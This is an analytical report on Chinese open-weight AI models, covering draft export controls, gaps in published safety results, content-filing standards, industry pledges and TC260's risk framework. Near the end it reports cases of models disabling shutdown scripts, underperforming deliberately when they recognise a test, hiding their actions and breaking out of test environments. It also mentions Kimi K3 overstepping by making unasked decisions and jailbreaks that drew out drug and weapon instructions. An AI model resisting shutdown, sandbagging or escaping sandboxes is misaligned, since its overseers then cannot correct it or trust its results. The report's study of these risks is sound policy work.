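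Webster disagrees with observers who took the first remark as a promise to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI give the two equal emphasis. Mandarin also generally uses one word for both safety and security, so the second remark can cover anything from a hacked power grid to an AI system that escapes its operators. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. That seems right, since a company can learn little from such general remarks about whether it may publish a particular model.

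The government endorsed openness again at the World Internet Conference, held in Wuzhen from 2 to 5 November 2026. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, co-hosts the annual event, whose theme that year was open source. Colville reports that Premier Li Qiang told delegates open source would help countries share the benefits of AI. Ministers from 20 countries, including Kazakhstan, South Africa, Iran and Zambia, agreed to cooperate more closely on open source.

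On one panel, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged that open release could worsen AI's safety problems and said the lab was exploring limits on some of its models' abilities. He added that closed models carry risks too. Colville worries that presenting open source as a Chinese virtue will make developers defensive about its dangers, but this researcher was willing to discuss them.

### State strategy or the companies' choice

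These endorsements could mean that open release is a state strategy. The strongest evidence is that the government could have stopped the releases and didn't. Webster infers that officials did not regard the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. However, allowing the releases is different from directing them, and none of the endorsements shows that an official told a company to publish its weights. Alibaba also closed Qwen4-Max two weeks after a state conference that celebrated open source.

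The companies' own accounts suggest that they chose open releases themselves and the state endorsed the choice later. Liang cited culture in 2024, and Justin Wong cited recognition, outside help and technical standards. Xi's speech came 18 months after R1's release, when Chinese open models were already popular abroad. Founders might not disclose official encouragement, but Alibaba's and Moonshot's changes of direction closely follow their commercial positions.

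Openness may mainly be a way for China to spread its technology while it is behind. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese companies as fast followers that gave up revenue but gained worldwide use and brand recognition, and came to compete seriously with American laboratories. This matches Yang Zhilin's view that it is usually laggards who open their models. If this is the main reason, support for openness should weaken as Chinese models approach the lead. The stricter licences on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max fit this prediction, and the government's October 2026 proposal partly fits it.

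### The draft export rules

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposal on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm JT&N, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence.

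According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover AI systems that generate malicious code and alter it to escape detection, if they meet performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also cover high-performance AI agents for use in those settings. Software that uses AI to find vulnerabilities also has defensive uses, so it would need a licence instead of being banned if it met certain benchmarks.

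This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that can do both. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is good at exploiting software flaws, but Moonshot presents it as a tool for finding and repairing them. JT&N thinks it may matter whether a developer designed a system mainly for sensitive uses, a test that would favour general-purpose models.

A separate clause covers the most capable models, whatever their cyber skill. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model passed any one of these thresholds:

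- **Computation:** the developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- **Size:** it has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **World-leading ability:** it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, use, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computation threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The size threshold of 2 trillion parameters has more effect because Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts designs, which need less computation to train than other models of the same size. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceeded it. No DeepSeek model did, though ChinaTalk thought the next one might. A developer could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model.

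The top-ten test is the vaguest. The ministries did not say whose rankings would count, and one high ranking might be enough. A cheap model of moderate ability could qualify because many people use it. Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a developer could avoid this threshold by waiting until newer models pushed its model out of the top ten.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. The law firms Akin and JT&N treat such data as a separate reason for control. If they are right, the rules would cover many more models.

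### Weights on foreign websites

Developers usually publish their weights on Hugging Face, an American website, so a licensing rule for weights might seem to end the practice. The ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to 谢 and 黄's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The table applies this test to a model that would need a licence.

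| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | An export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
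| Users download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

With an automatic licence, Moonshot could publish a successor to K3 almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. Officials would still learn of the release before the weights became impossible to recall. Akin reports automatic licences only for technologies on the restricted list, so a developer whose model fell under the malicious-code ban apparently could not get one.

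It is less clear how the rules apply to agreements with foreign hosting companies, such as those that K3's licence requires. JT&N lists licensing a model's weights for use abroad as an activity that companies must now register, but the weights covered by these agreements are already public, which should put them outside the controls. According to the ministry's answers to journalists, reported in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), companies have to judge for themselves whether a planned export falls within the rules.

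### What is already in force

The bans and licences are still proposals. Public comment closed on 15 November, and JT&N wrote two days later that the catalogue was still at the consultation stage. JT&N also warned companies not to treat the promised automatic licences as if they already existed.

The duty to register took effect at once. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires companies to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, until the final catalogue takes effect. The duty also covers exports already under way. Actions that require registration include selling a technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use and passing control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry's form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release, because people can download files without signing a contract. ChinaTalk found no such interim duty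 in earlier revisions of the catalogue and believes officials are collecting information before they settle the rules.

Registration does not seem to have delayed releases much. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that on 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so it presumably registered because of another threshold or as a precaution.

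### Whether the government will curb open weights

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to fear dissidents with uncensored models, though people who expect a crackdown often suppose it will. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, so a dissident with a powerful model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed. The most capable models can also need hardware worth millions of dollars.

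He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible reason for a crackdown. He wrote this in August 2026, when Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models at attacking software. That gap is less reassuring now, because K3.1 Pro is much better at it than K3.

The October draft shows that officials now take this danger more seriously, but it would do little to stop people from misusing a general-purpose model with published weights. If a foreign bank wanted Moonshot to install a new 3-trillion-parameter model on its servers, it would have to wait for an ordinary licence. If Moonshot published the same weights, it could get an automatic licence, and the bank and any criminal with enough hardware could then download them. Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain the difference either, since publication reveals more than a private installation does. Officials most likely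 want to keep the benefits of open release while preventing foreigners from buying Chinese technology outright.

That concern has precedents. In 2020 China added algorithms to the same catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times. ChinaTalk connects the trigger about foreign owners with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review reversed the deal. An opinion column in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), supports the draft as a way to stop others from taking whole technologies in which China now leads.

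Other analysts expect the limits to tighten. Charles Li of TeamT5, a security company, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets as they catch up with American ones. Officials could then tighten the rules without a new law by processing automatic licences more slowly or classifying more models under the malicious-code ban. Even the present uncertainty is a problem for foreign companies that plan to build on future Chinese models, as Shivam (2026) noted for Indian businesses in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

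The draft also gives developers an incentive to release large models before the rules become final, according to ChinaTalk, because weights that are already public stay outside the controls. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold, during the consultation, so the draft did not amount to an immediate ban on publishing large models. It is still unclear what the ministries will allow once the catalogue is final. In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson.

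## What safety documents came with the releases

China's draft export rules sort models by size, training computation and ranking, none of which measures how a model responds to a request for help with a crime. To learn that, a bank or a hosting company depends first on what the developer has published. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reported that Chinese developers seldom publish safety results. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%.

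### How SemiAnalysis counted

| What the researchers found | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not explained in the press reports | 13 | 1.5% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. Its 13 models may have come with documents that discussed safety without giving a result.

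Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes how researchers recorded each model's release date, licence and weight availability. They then searched model cards (the short descriptions developers publish with a model), release notes and technical reports. A document counted only if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model, for example on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. "The model refused 96 of 100 requests for malware" would count, but "we tested the model extensively for safety" would not.

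The researchers did not apply a result for a company's main model to its other sizes and versions. This is reasonable, since a small or compressed version can refuse less reliably than the large one, but it makes a company's percentage depend heavily on how the company packages its models. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and tests only the largest scores 10%, while one that releases and tests a single model scores 100% for the same amount of testing. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned readers not to turn its company percentages into a safety ranking.

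The overall figure is less fragile. The 857 models include 116 research models, which few people use, but leaving those out would raise the share to at most 4.2% (31 of 741). The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published safety results, so it may understate what Chinese companies do now. It mixes open and closed models, so it doesn't show whether companies disclose more when they publish the weights.

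SemiAnalysis also cautioned that a company may test a model and keep the results private. The count therefore covers only what outsiders can check. The firm gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but their percentage might also be low if all their small and experimental releases were counted.

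The nine results available by launch matter most for open weights, because a developer that finds a fault later can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Autumn 2026: Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two major models came out after SemiAnalysis stopped counting, both with some safety information. Moonshot's internal exploit scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without the cyber filter, would meet the definition because they are specific results about a named model.

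Alibaba said its tests found no evidence that Qwen4-Max gives significant help with dangerous tasks. This statement is harder to classify because it reports a finding about a named model but doesn't specify which tasks Alibaba tried or how much help the company would have considered significant.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched K3 in July 2026 with a post that included 35 benchmark scores for coding, office work, reasoning and vision. None of them measured misuse. One of the three limitations listed in the post bears on safety. Moonshot said that because it had trained K3 on long, difficult tasks, the model might make unexpected decisions for the user when it met a small problem or an unclear instruction, which the company called "excessive proactiveness." It advised customers who needed firm limits to write them into the model's instructions.

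This warning is useful and more candid than many, but Moonshot did not say how often K3 oversteps or what the most serious case was. The warning could describe a nuisance, such as an agent renaming a file without asking, or something dangerous, such as an agent deleting a customer database.

The model card that Moonshot AI published with the weights has no safety section, but a footnote to the scores on Moonshot's own coding test gives some figures on refusals. Some of the test's 80 tasks concern cybersecurity and safety, and according to the footnote, competing models declined some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sent 10 to its cyber safeguard, and GPT-5.5 refused 3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 1 and passed 13 to an older Claude model, which takes over requests that Fable 5 declines. Moonshot gave no figure for K3. The British and American government institutes had found that K3's safeguards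 did not stop it from trying to write attacks, so it may well have declined none.

Moonshot disclosed these refusals to make the comparison of coding skill fairer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 on the test and K3 scored 72.9. If the score is the percentage of tasks solved, and if GPT-5.6 Sol got no credit for the 10 tasks it declined, the refusals lowered its score by up to 12.5 points. Without them, it could have scored as high as 77.3, above K3. A developer that trains its model to refuse more can therefore fall in the rankings that attract users.

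Moonshot also promised a full technical report on K3. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, a third-party summary of the release, lists a cyber-capability evaluation among its results but doesn't make clear who carried it out. The evaluation may be the one by the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek published V4 in two sizes in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has about 44 pages of main text but no safety section. It describes in detail the model's design, its training and the infrastructure for running it. DeepSeek tested V4 on general knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and agent tasks, and had people judge its Chinese writing and office work. It also surveyed 85 employees on whether V4 could become their main coding model, and 52% said yes. None of these evaluations tests whether the model refuses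 harmful requests or what it could help an attacker do.

DeepSeek may have done safety training without reporting it. To make V4, it first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate more than ten of them. It names only some of the fields, so one specialist could have been trained to refuse harmful requests. The paper's closing discussion of limitations is about engineering, such as the complexity of the design and two training techniques that work for reasons the team doesn't yet understand.

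During training, V4 ran commands inside sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, and DeepSeek logged every command and its result. A safety team could search this log for attempts by the model to leave the sandbox or cheat on a task. DeepSeek says the log is for resuming interrupted work, tracing changes and replaying sessions, and does not report searching it for such attempts.

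The second document is a short model card, which DeepSeek (2026) calls "Technical Documentation". DeepSeek may have written it because of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, since its headings closely resemble those of the code's form. It covers the model's size, licence, intended uses and training data, from which DeepSeek says it removes sensitive information such as credit card numbers. Under acceptable use, the card says that people who use V4 through the API must follow DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the model it lists only the MIT licence, which leaves DeepSeek little control over how they use it.

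According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a separate public document on how its models work that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, uses specialised data to bring models closer to human values, and is developing internal systems for managing risk. These claims aren't linked to a particular model and include no results, so they fall outside SemiAnalysis's definition.

### Qwen3 and Kimi K2

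In 2025 Alibaba put much of its published safety work into a separate model. The Qwen3 technical report, published in May, concentrates on design, training and benchmark scores. In September Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a filter model that labels a user's request or another model's answer safe, unsafe or controversial. A company that runs Qwen3 can use the filter to block whatever it labels unsafe and can decide for itself how to handle the controversial cases, so a children's tutoring service could be stricter than a publisher of crime novels.

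Qwen3Guard partly makes up for the guardrails on a developer's own service, which aren't included with downloaded weights. A small hospital or start-up that couldn't build its own filter can download this one. But it works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it, and a criminal with a private copy of Qwen3 will not. Tests of Qwen3Guard measure how well it classifies text, so they are little help in predicting what Qwen3 would write without it.

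Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 came closer to testing the model itself. It has a section on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Moonshot tried both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and compared K2 with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The comparison helps in judging marginal risk because it gives some idea of whether K2 was easier to misuse than the open models people could already download.

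The tests apply to Kimi-K2-Instruct and provide little information about Kimi-K2-Base, which had no refusal training to test. They also measure how readily K2 would comply with an attacker, but not how much its help would benefit the attacker.

### DeepSeek-R1, eight months later

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper that had little on safety. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a revised version with a safety evaluation, which is a good example of disclosure but came eight months after the weights. Peer review probably helped, since a journal's referees can ask for tests before they approve a paper, while nobody has that power over a report a company posts on its own.

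DeepSeek evaluated R1 both alone, as a person who downloads the weights would have it, and with the external risk-control system that filters its hosted service. The company rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, roughly equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the filtered version as safer. It also acknowledged that open models are easy to jailbreak. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a commentary from a group that studies Chinese media, highlighted one result, a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

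The two forms can give very different impressions of the same model. The numbers in the table below are invented, except for the threefold ratio between R1 and a rival. The table assumes that testers send each model 1,000 jailbreak prompts and that DeepSeek's filters stop 90% of the harmful answers R1 would otherwise give.

| Who is using the model | What could stop a harmful answer | Harmful answers per 1,000 jailbreaks |
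|---|---|---|
| User of a rival's model | The rival's refusal training | 200 |
| User of DeepSeek's own service | R1's refusal training and DeepSeek's filters | 60 |
| Customer of a host that runs R1 without filters | R1's refusal training | 600 |
| Attacker who has trained away R1's refusals | Nothing | close to 1,000 |

DeepSeek also tested R1 without its filters, which made the company look worse but gave people who download the weights the information they most needed. If it had published only the figure for its own service, R1 would have looked more than three times as safe as the rival, and a host planning to run the weights without filters would have expected 60 harmful answers and got 600.

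Lingua Sinica doubted that the filters worked as well as DeepSeek claimed. Its colleagues at the China Media Project tried a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's website, where the risk-control system should have been running. They got instructions for making drugs and weapons in about five minutes. This informal trial shows that the filters could fail, but it doesn't measure how often.

The evaluation also came out eight months after the weights. By then people had been running R1, and the smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate it, on their own machines. Those smaller models would need their own tests, because training a model to imitate R1's reasoning doesn't necessarily train it to refuse the same requests.

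### Tests that no developer had published

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, according to The Indian Express. The R1 and K2 papers include jailbreak tests, which measure how often a model agrees to do something harmful. Capability tests, which measure how well the model could do it, matter more for open weights because downloaders can remove the refusals.

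To assess biological weapons risk, a tester might give the model to one group of people without laboratory training and only a search engine to another, then compare how far each group gets through a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work. The difference between the groups is a direct estimate of marginal risk. To assess loss-of-control risk, a tester might check whether an agent hides its abilities, takes permissions nobody gave it or ignores an order to stop.

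Moonshot's scores for K3.1 Pro cover cyber risk fairly well, since they include comparisons with K3 and another open model. The company's warning about K3's proactiveness touches on loss of control but contains no measurements. Outsiders have covered some of the rest. For example, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that Fangcun AI tested in October 2026 whether an updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would resist being shut down.

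American safety reports cover more of these dangers but have their own weaknesses. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked experts to grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index*. The experts found that even the companies that published the most had tested for a narrow range of risks and used outside reviewers who were not truly independent.

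### Why developers publish so little

Chinese law gives developers little reason to publish tests of this kind. SemiAnalysis noted that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require a developer to assess or disclose what its most capable models could do. Chinese companies put more work into the practices the rules require, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised several of these practices, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

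The same reviewers gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failing marks for their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how a company will identify and handle dangerous capabilities. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that neither company had published one at the time. Without such a policy, a company hasn't committed to any particular test, so outsiders can't point to a promised test that it skipped.

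Regulation doesn't explain everything, because developers under the same rules behave differently. Z.AI told the institute more about how it assesses risk than it had before. Commercial incentives probably matter too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 paper, suggests that current conditions may give developers little incentive to disclose how they manage risk.

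DeepSeek published an unflattering jailbreak rate for R1, and a critic used it to argue that China lags on safety. A company that publishes nothing gives its critics no such number to cite. Publishing results would hurt a developer less if every developer had to report the same tests, because readers could then see whether a poor score was unusual.

Some developers may also regard safety as the job of whoever runs the model. Moonshot's advice to put limits in K3's instructions suggests this, as does Alibaba's release of a filter that other companies can install. Sharing the work is sensible, since a hospital running the model knows its patients better than Moonshot does. But the hospital can only choose suitable protections if it knows how the model behaves without them, and the developer is in the best position to measure that before release.

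Cost is a weaker excuse. Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's model through the public API, without funding, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. A biological test with human volunteers would be much more expensive, but a company that can train a model of V4's size can clearly afford refusal and shutdown tests.

A developer could also worry that publishing a test of dangerous skills would teach attackers which methods work. That is a good reason to keep the questions secret, particularly for biology, but the developer can still publish the scores, as Moonshot did with its internal test of software exploits.

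## Chinese content rules and industry safety commitments

Chinese developers publish few safety results, but they must by law test any chatbot they offer to the Chinese public. The main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. They list what a service must not produce and require a security assessment and a filing with regulators.

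TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the details of the assessment. Its basic requirements, published in early 2024, gave the assessment clear criteria, according to SESEC, a project that reports on Chinese standards for European standards bodies. A national standard based on those requirements, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. About 40 organisations drafted it, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud but not Moonshot.

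### From training data to filing

A start-up that wants to launch a public chatbot using a model it trained itself must check a random sample of text from each website or supplier for "illegal and unhealthy" content before collecting the data. The limit is 5%, so the start-up cannot use a web forum if 60 of the 1,000 posts it samples are bad. After collecting the data, it must check each source again and then filter everything. To test the filter, people must read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software must check at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

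The start-up then needs three banks of test questions, which it has to update every month.

| What the test measures | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | at least 90% safe in both checks |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | at least 500 | at least 300 | refuses at least 95% |
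| Whether the model answers what it should | at least 500 | at least 300 | refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse all political questions. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a model that refused to discuss the Long March would lose marks.

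The start-up must also meet requirements for the service around the model. It must screen what users type and suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It also needs staff to monitor the service and a channel for complaints. Users must be able to keep their conversations out of future training, through an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot can, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. After launch, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report the matter. If it finds someone using the chatbot for illegal activity, it must act against the user, for example by suspending the account, and keep the records. Inspectors can ask the provider to explain where its training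 data came from, and can order it to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its December 2025 *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that it is unclear how closely companies follow all this while they rush to release new models. The standard is formally only recommended, but it exists partly to support filing, so a company that wants to run a public chatbot has a practical reason to meet at least the parts officials check.

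### What counts as unsafe

An answer fails the safety test if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which the standard divides into five groups. The example requests in this table are invented. The model would fail if it complied with any of the first four, or gave a badly wrong answer to the last.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Write a leaflet calling for the overthrow of the socialist system |
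| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Write a job advertisement that rejects applicants from one province |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Reproduce a competitor's confidential designs |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Work out this woman's medical history from her posts |
| Errors in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | Can I take these two medicines together? |

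The first group begins with subversion, harm to the national image and separatism, and also includes terrorism, violence, pornography and false information. Many of these would count as unsafe in any country, but the order and the number of questions show what the drafters cared about most. CSET reads the standards as a response to the leadership's concern that AI tools could produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

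The pass marks apply to average scores, so a model can fail badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 10 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 10 and safe answers to the rest would score 99%. A political risk with 50 questions in the bank would have about 25 in the draw, and a model that failed all 25 but passed everything else would score 97.5%.

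None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping control. A request for malware could fall under "other content prohibited by laws", the last item in the first group, but a developer could fill that category with questions about something else. Like the jailbreak tests in the R1 and K2 papers, the filing tests measure what a model will say, not how much it could help an attacker. A completed filing is therefore good evidence that a company tested its chatbot for political content and discrimination, but weak evidence about the dangers that matter most for open weights.

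### Downloads and in-house use

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not mention weights posted for download. A developer that posts weights is not generating content for anyone, and the person who runs the model is closer to the rules' definition of a provider. Most of the duties would also make no sense for a download. For example, Moonshot can suspend a user of its own chatbot but not someone running Kimi K2 on a private machine.

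Moonshot is responsible for what its Kimi chatbot tells the Chinese public. If a travel company in Beijing builds K2 into a public app, the travel company becomes a provider and has to meet the content rules itself, even though it did not train the model. A hospital in Chengdu that runs Qwen only for its own doctors does not have these duties, and neither does a hosting company in Frankfurt that sells access to K2 in Germany. Chinese regulators could act to block the hosting company if it served mainland users.

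The rules don't cover the hospital because they exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This is often called a research exemption, though it also covers ordinary in-house use, and it applies however capable the model is. The Interim Measures would cover a small shopping chatbot with almost no dangerous capabilities from its first day, but would not apply to a laboratory that trained a model that is excellent at breaking into computers until the laboratory opened a service to the public.

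The national standard comes closest to dealing with private copies in its rules for models that run on a user's device, such as a phone. The provider has to activate the service through official channels, install a keyword filter on the device and send security updates. A phone maker can do this because it controls the software, but Alibaba does not control downloaded copies of Qwen.

The rules do influence released weights indirectly. The 90% test applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company cannot rely only on its chatbot's filters and has to train the model itself to avoid forbidden content. If it later publishes the same weights, they retain the effects of that training, and Webster notes that Chinese models carry some political discipline in their weights at release. Users can weaken this with further training, just as they can remove other refusals.

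China therefore already has a way to make companies test a model on its own, and officials could add cyber or biological questions to those tests. They would also have to change when the duty applies, because it does not now cover a developer that publishes weights without offering a chatbot in China. The Commerce Ministry's October 2026 draft treats weights as exports and does not require safety tests.

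### What companies promised in December 2024

Industry promises fill part of this gap. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry group that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. DeepSeek signed, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Alibaba also signed, but it is unclear whether Moonshot did.

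The companies agreed to set up teams to manage safety risks and to red-team their models for severe threats. They promised to protect their data and infrastructure, to be open about their models' abilities and limitations, and to do more research into the risks of advanced models. They also promised suitable safety measures for open-source projects, the commitment that bears most directly on DeepSeek and Alibaba.

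The commitments are loosely worded, so a company can publish a model without its hosted filters and still argue that refusal training was a suitable measure. The commitment to be transparent about limitations is just as easy to satisfy. DeepSeek's V4 report, published 16 months after the company signed, discusses only engineering limitations.

In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories described what they had done to carry out the commitments. Many voluntary pledges produce less follow-up, but a company's account of its own procedures doesn't measure how often a particular model can be jailbroken. The same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, presented a successor, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. According to ITHome, it adds sections on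 international cooperation and on preventing risks from the most advanced models. The academy said it would work with the signatories on further disclosures and on testing.

SemiAnalysis's count suggests that the promised openness had led to few published results by September 2026. Independent tests under the academy's plan could change this if the academy releases scores for named models.

Singer thought the commitments might matter more than their wording suggests, because Chinese industry pledges tend to follow government priorities. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same alliance helped prepare an industry pledge that later became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Commitments on open weights could also lead to binding rules, but these would have to apply before release, whereas the earlier rules governed services that a regulator could correct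 after launch.

### The comparison with Seoul

Singer believed the Chinese drafters drew directly on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of the wording is identical, and both texts cover red-teaming, transparency and internal responsibility for safety. Zhipu, now Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the following February that more Chinese companies had joined.

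The main difference is that Seoul signatories agreed to decide in advance which risks they would consider intolerable, while the Chinese commitments have no such red lines. The UK government's announcement of the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says that in extreme cases signatories will not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce. They also agreed to publish the frameworks they would use to make that decision.

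If Moonshot had promised in 2025 not to publish the weights of any model that solved more than 85% of its exploit tasks, it could have released the filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81.0%, but not the unfiltered version, which scored 90.5%. Outsiders could have checked the decision against that promise. Under the Chinese commitments, Moonshot, if it is a signatory, can only say that it took suitable measures. Even with a numerical limit, a developer using its own test could choose easy or hard tasks, and it would have to allow for capabilities that attackers might add by retraining.

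Singer suggested that the Chinese side left out red lines because the government wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Another possible reason is that a fixed limit is more awkward for a company that publishes weights. Such a company can't respond to a high test score by adding filters, so it mostly has to weaken the model or keep it private.

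### A government framework that covers loss of control

TC260 has also published three annual versions of a broader guide to AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first, from 2024, is non-binding guidance, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. The second, from September 2025, divided risks into finer categories and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

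Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Its subject matter is much closer to that of American laboratories' safety reports than the chatbot standard's 31 risks are.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions nobody gave it, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators or ignore instructions. A box in the text describes cases the industry has reported, without naming the models or their developers. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test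 environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 notes that open models' safeguards can be removed and their copies cannot be repaired, but it also lists weaknesses of closed models. A closed model's developer alone sets the safeguards, so outsiders can hardly audit them and customers cannot adjust them. The committee adds that these safeguards can be poor at distinguishing between situations.

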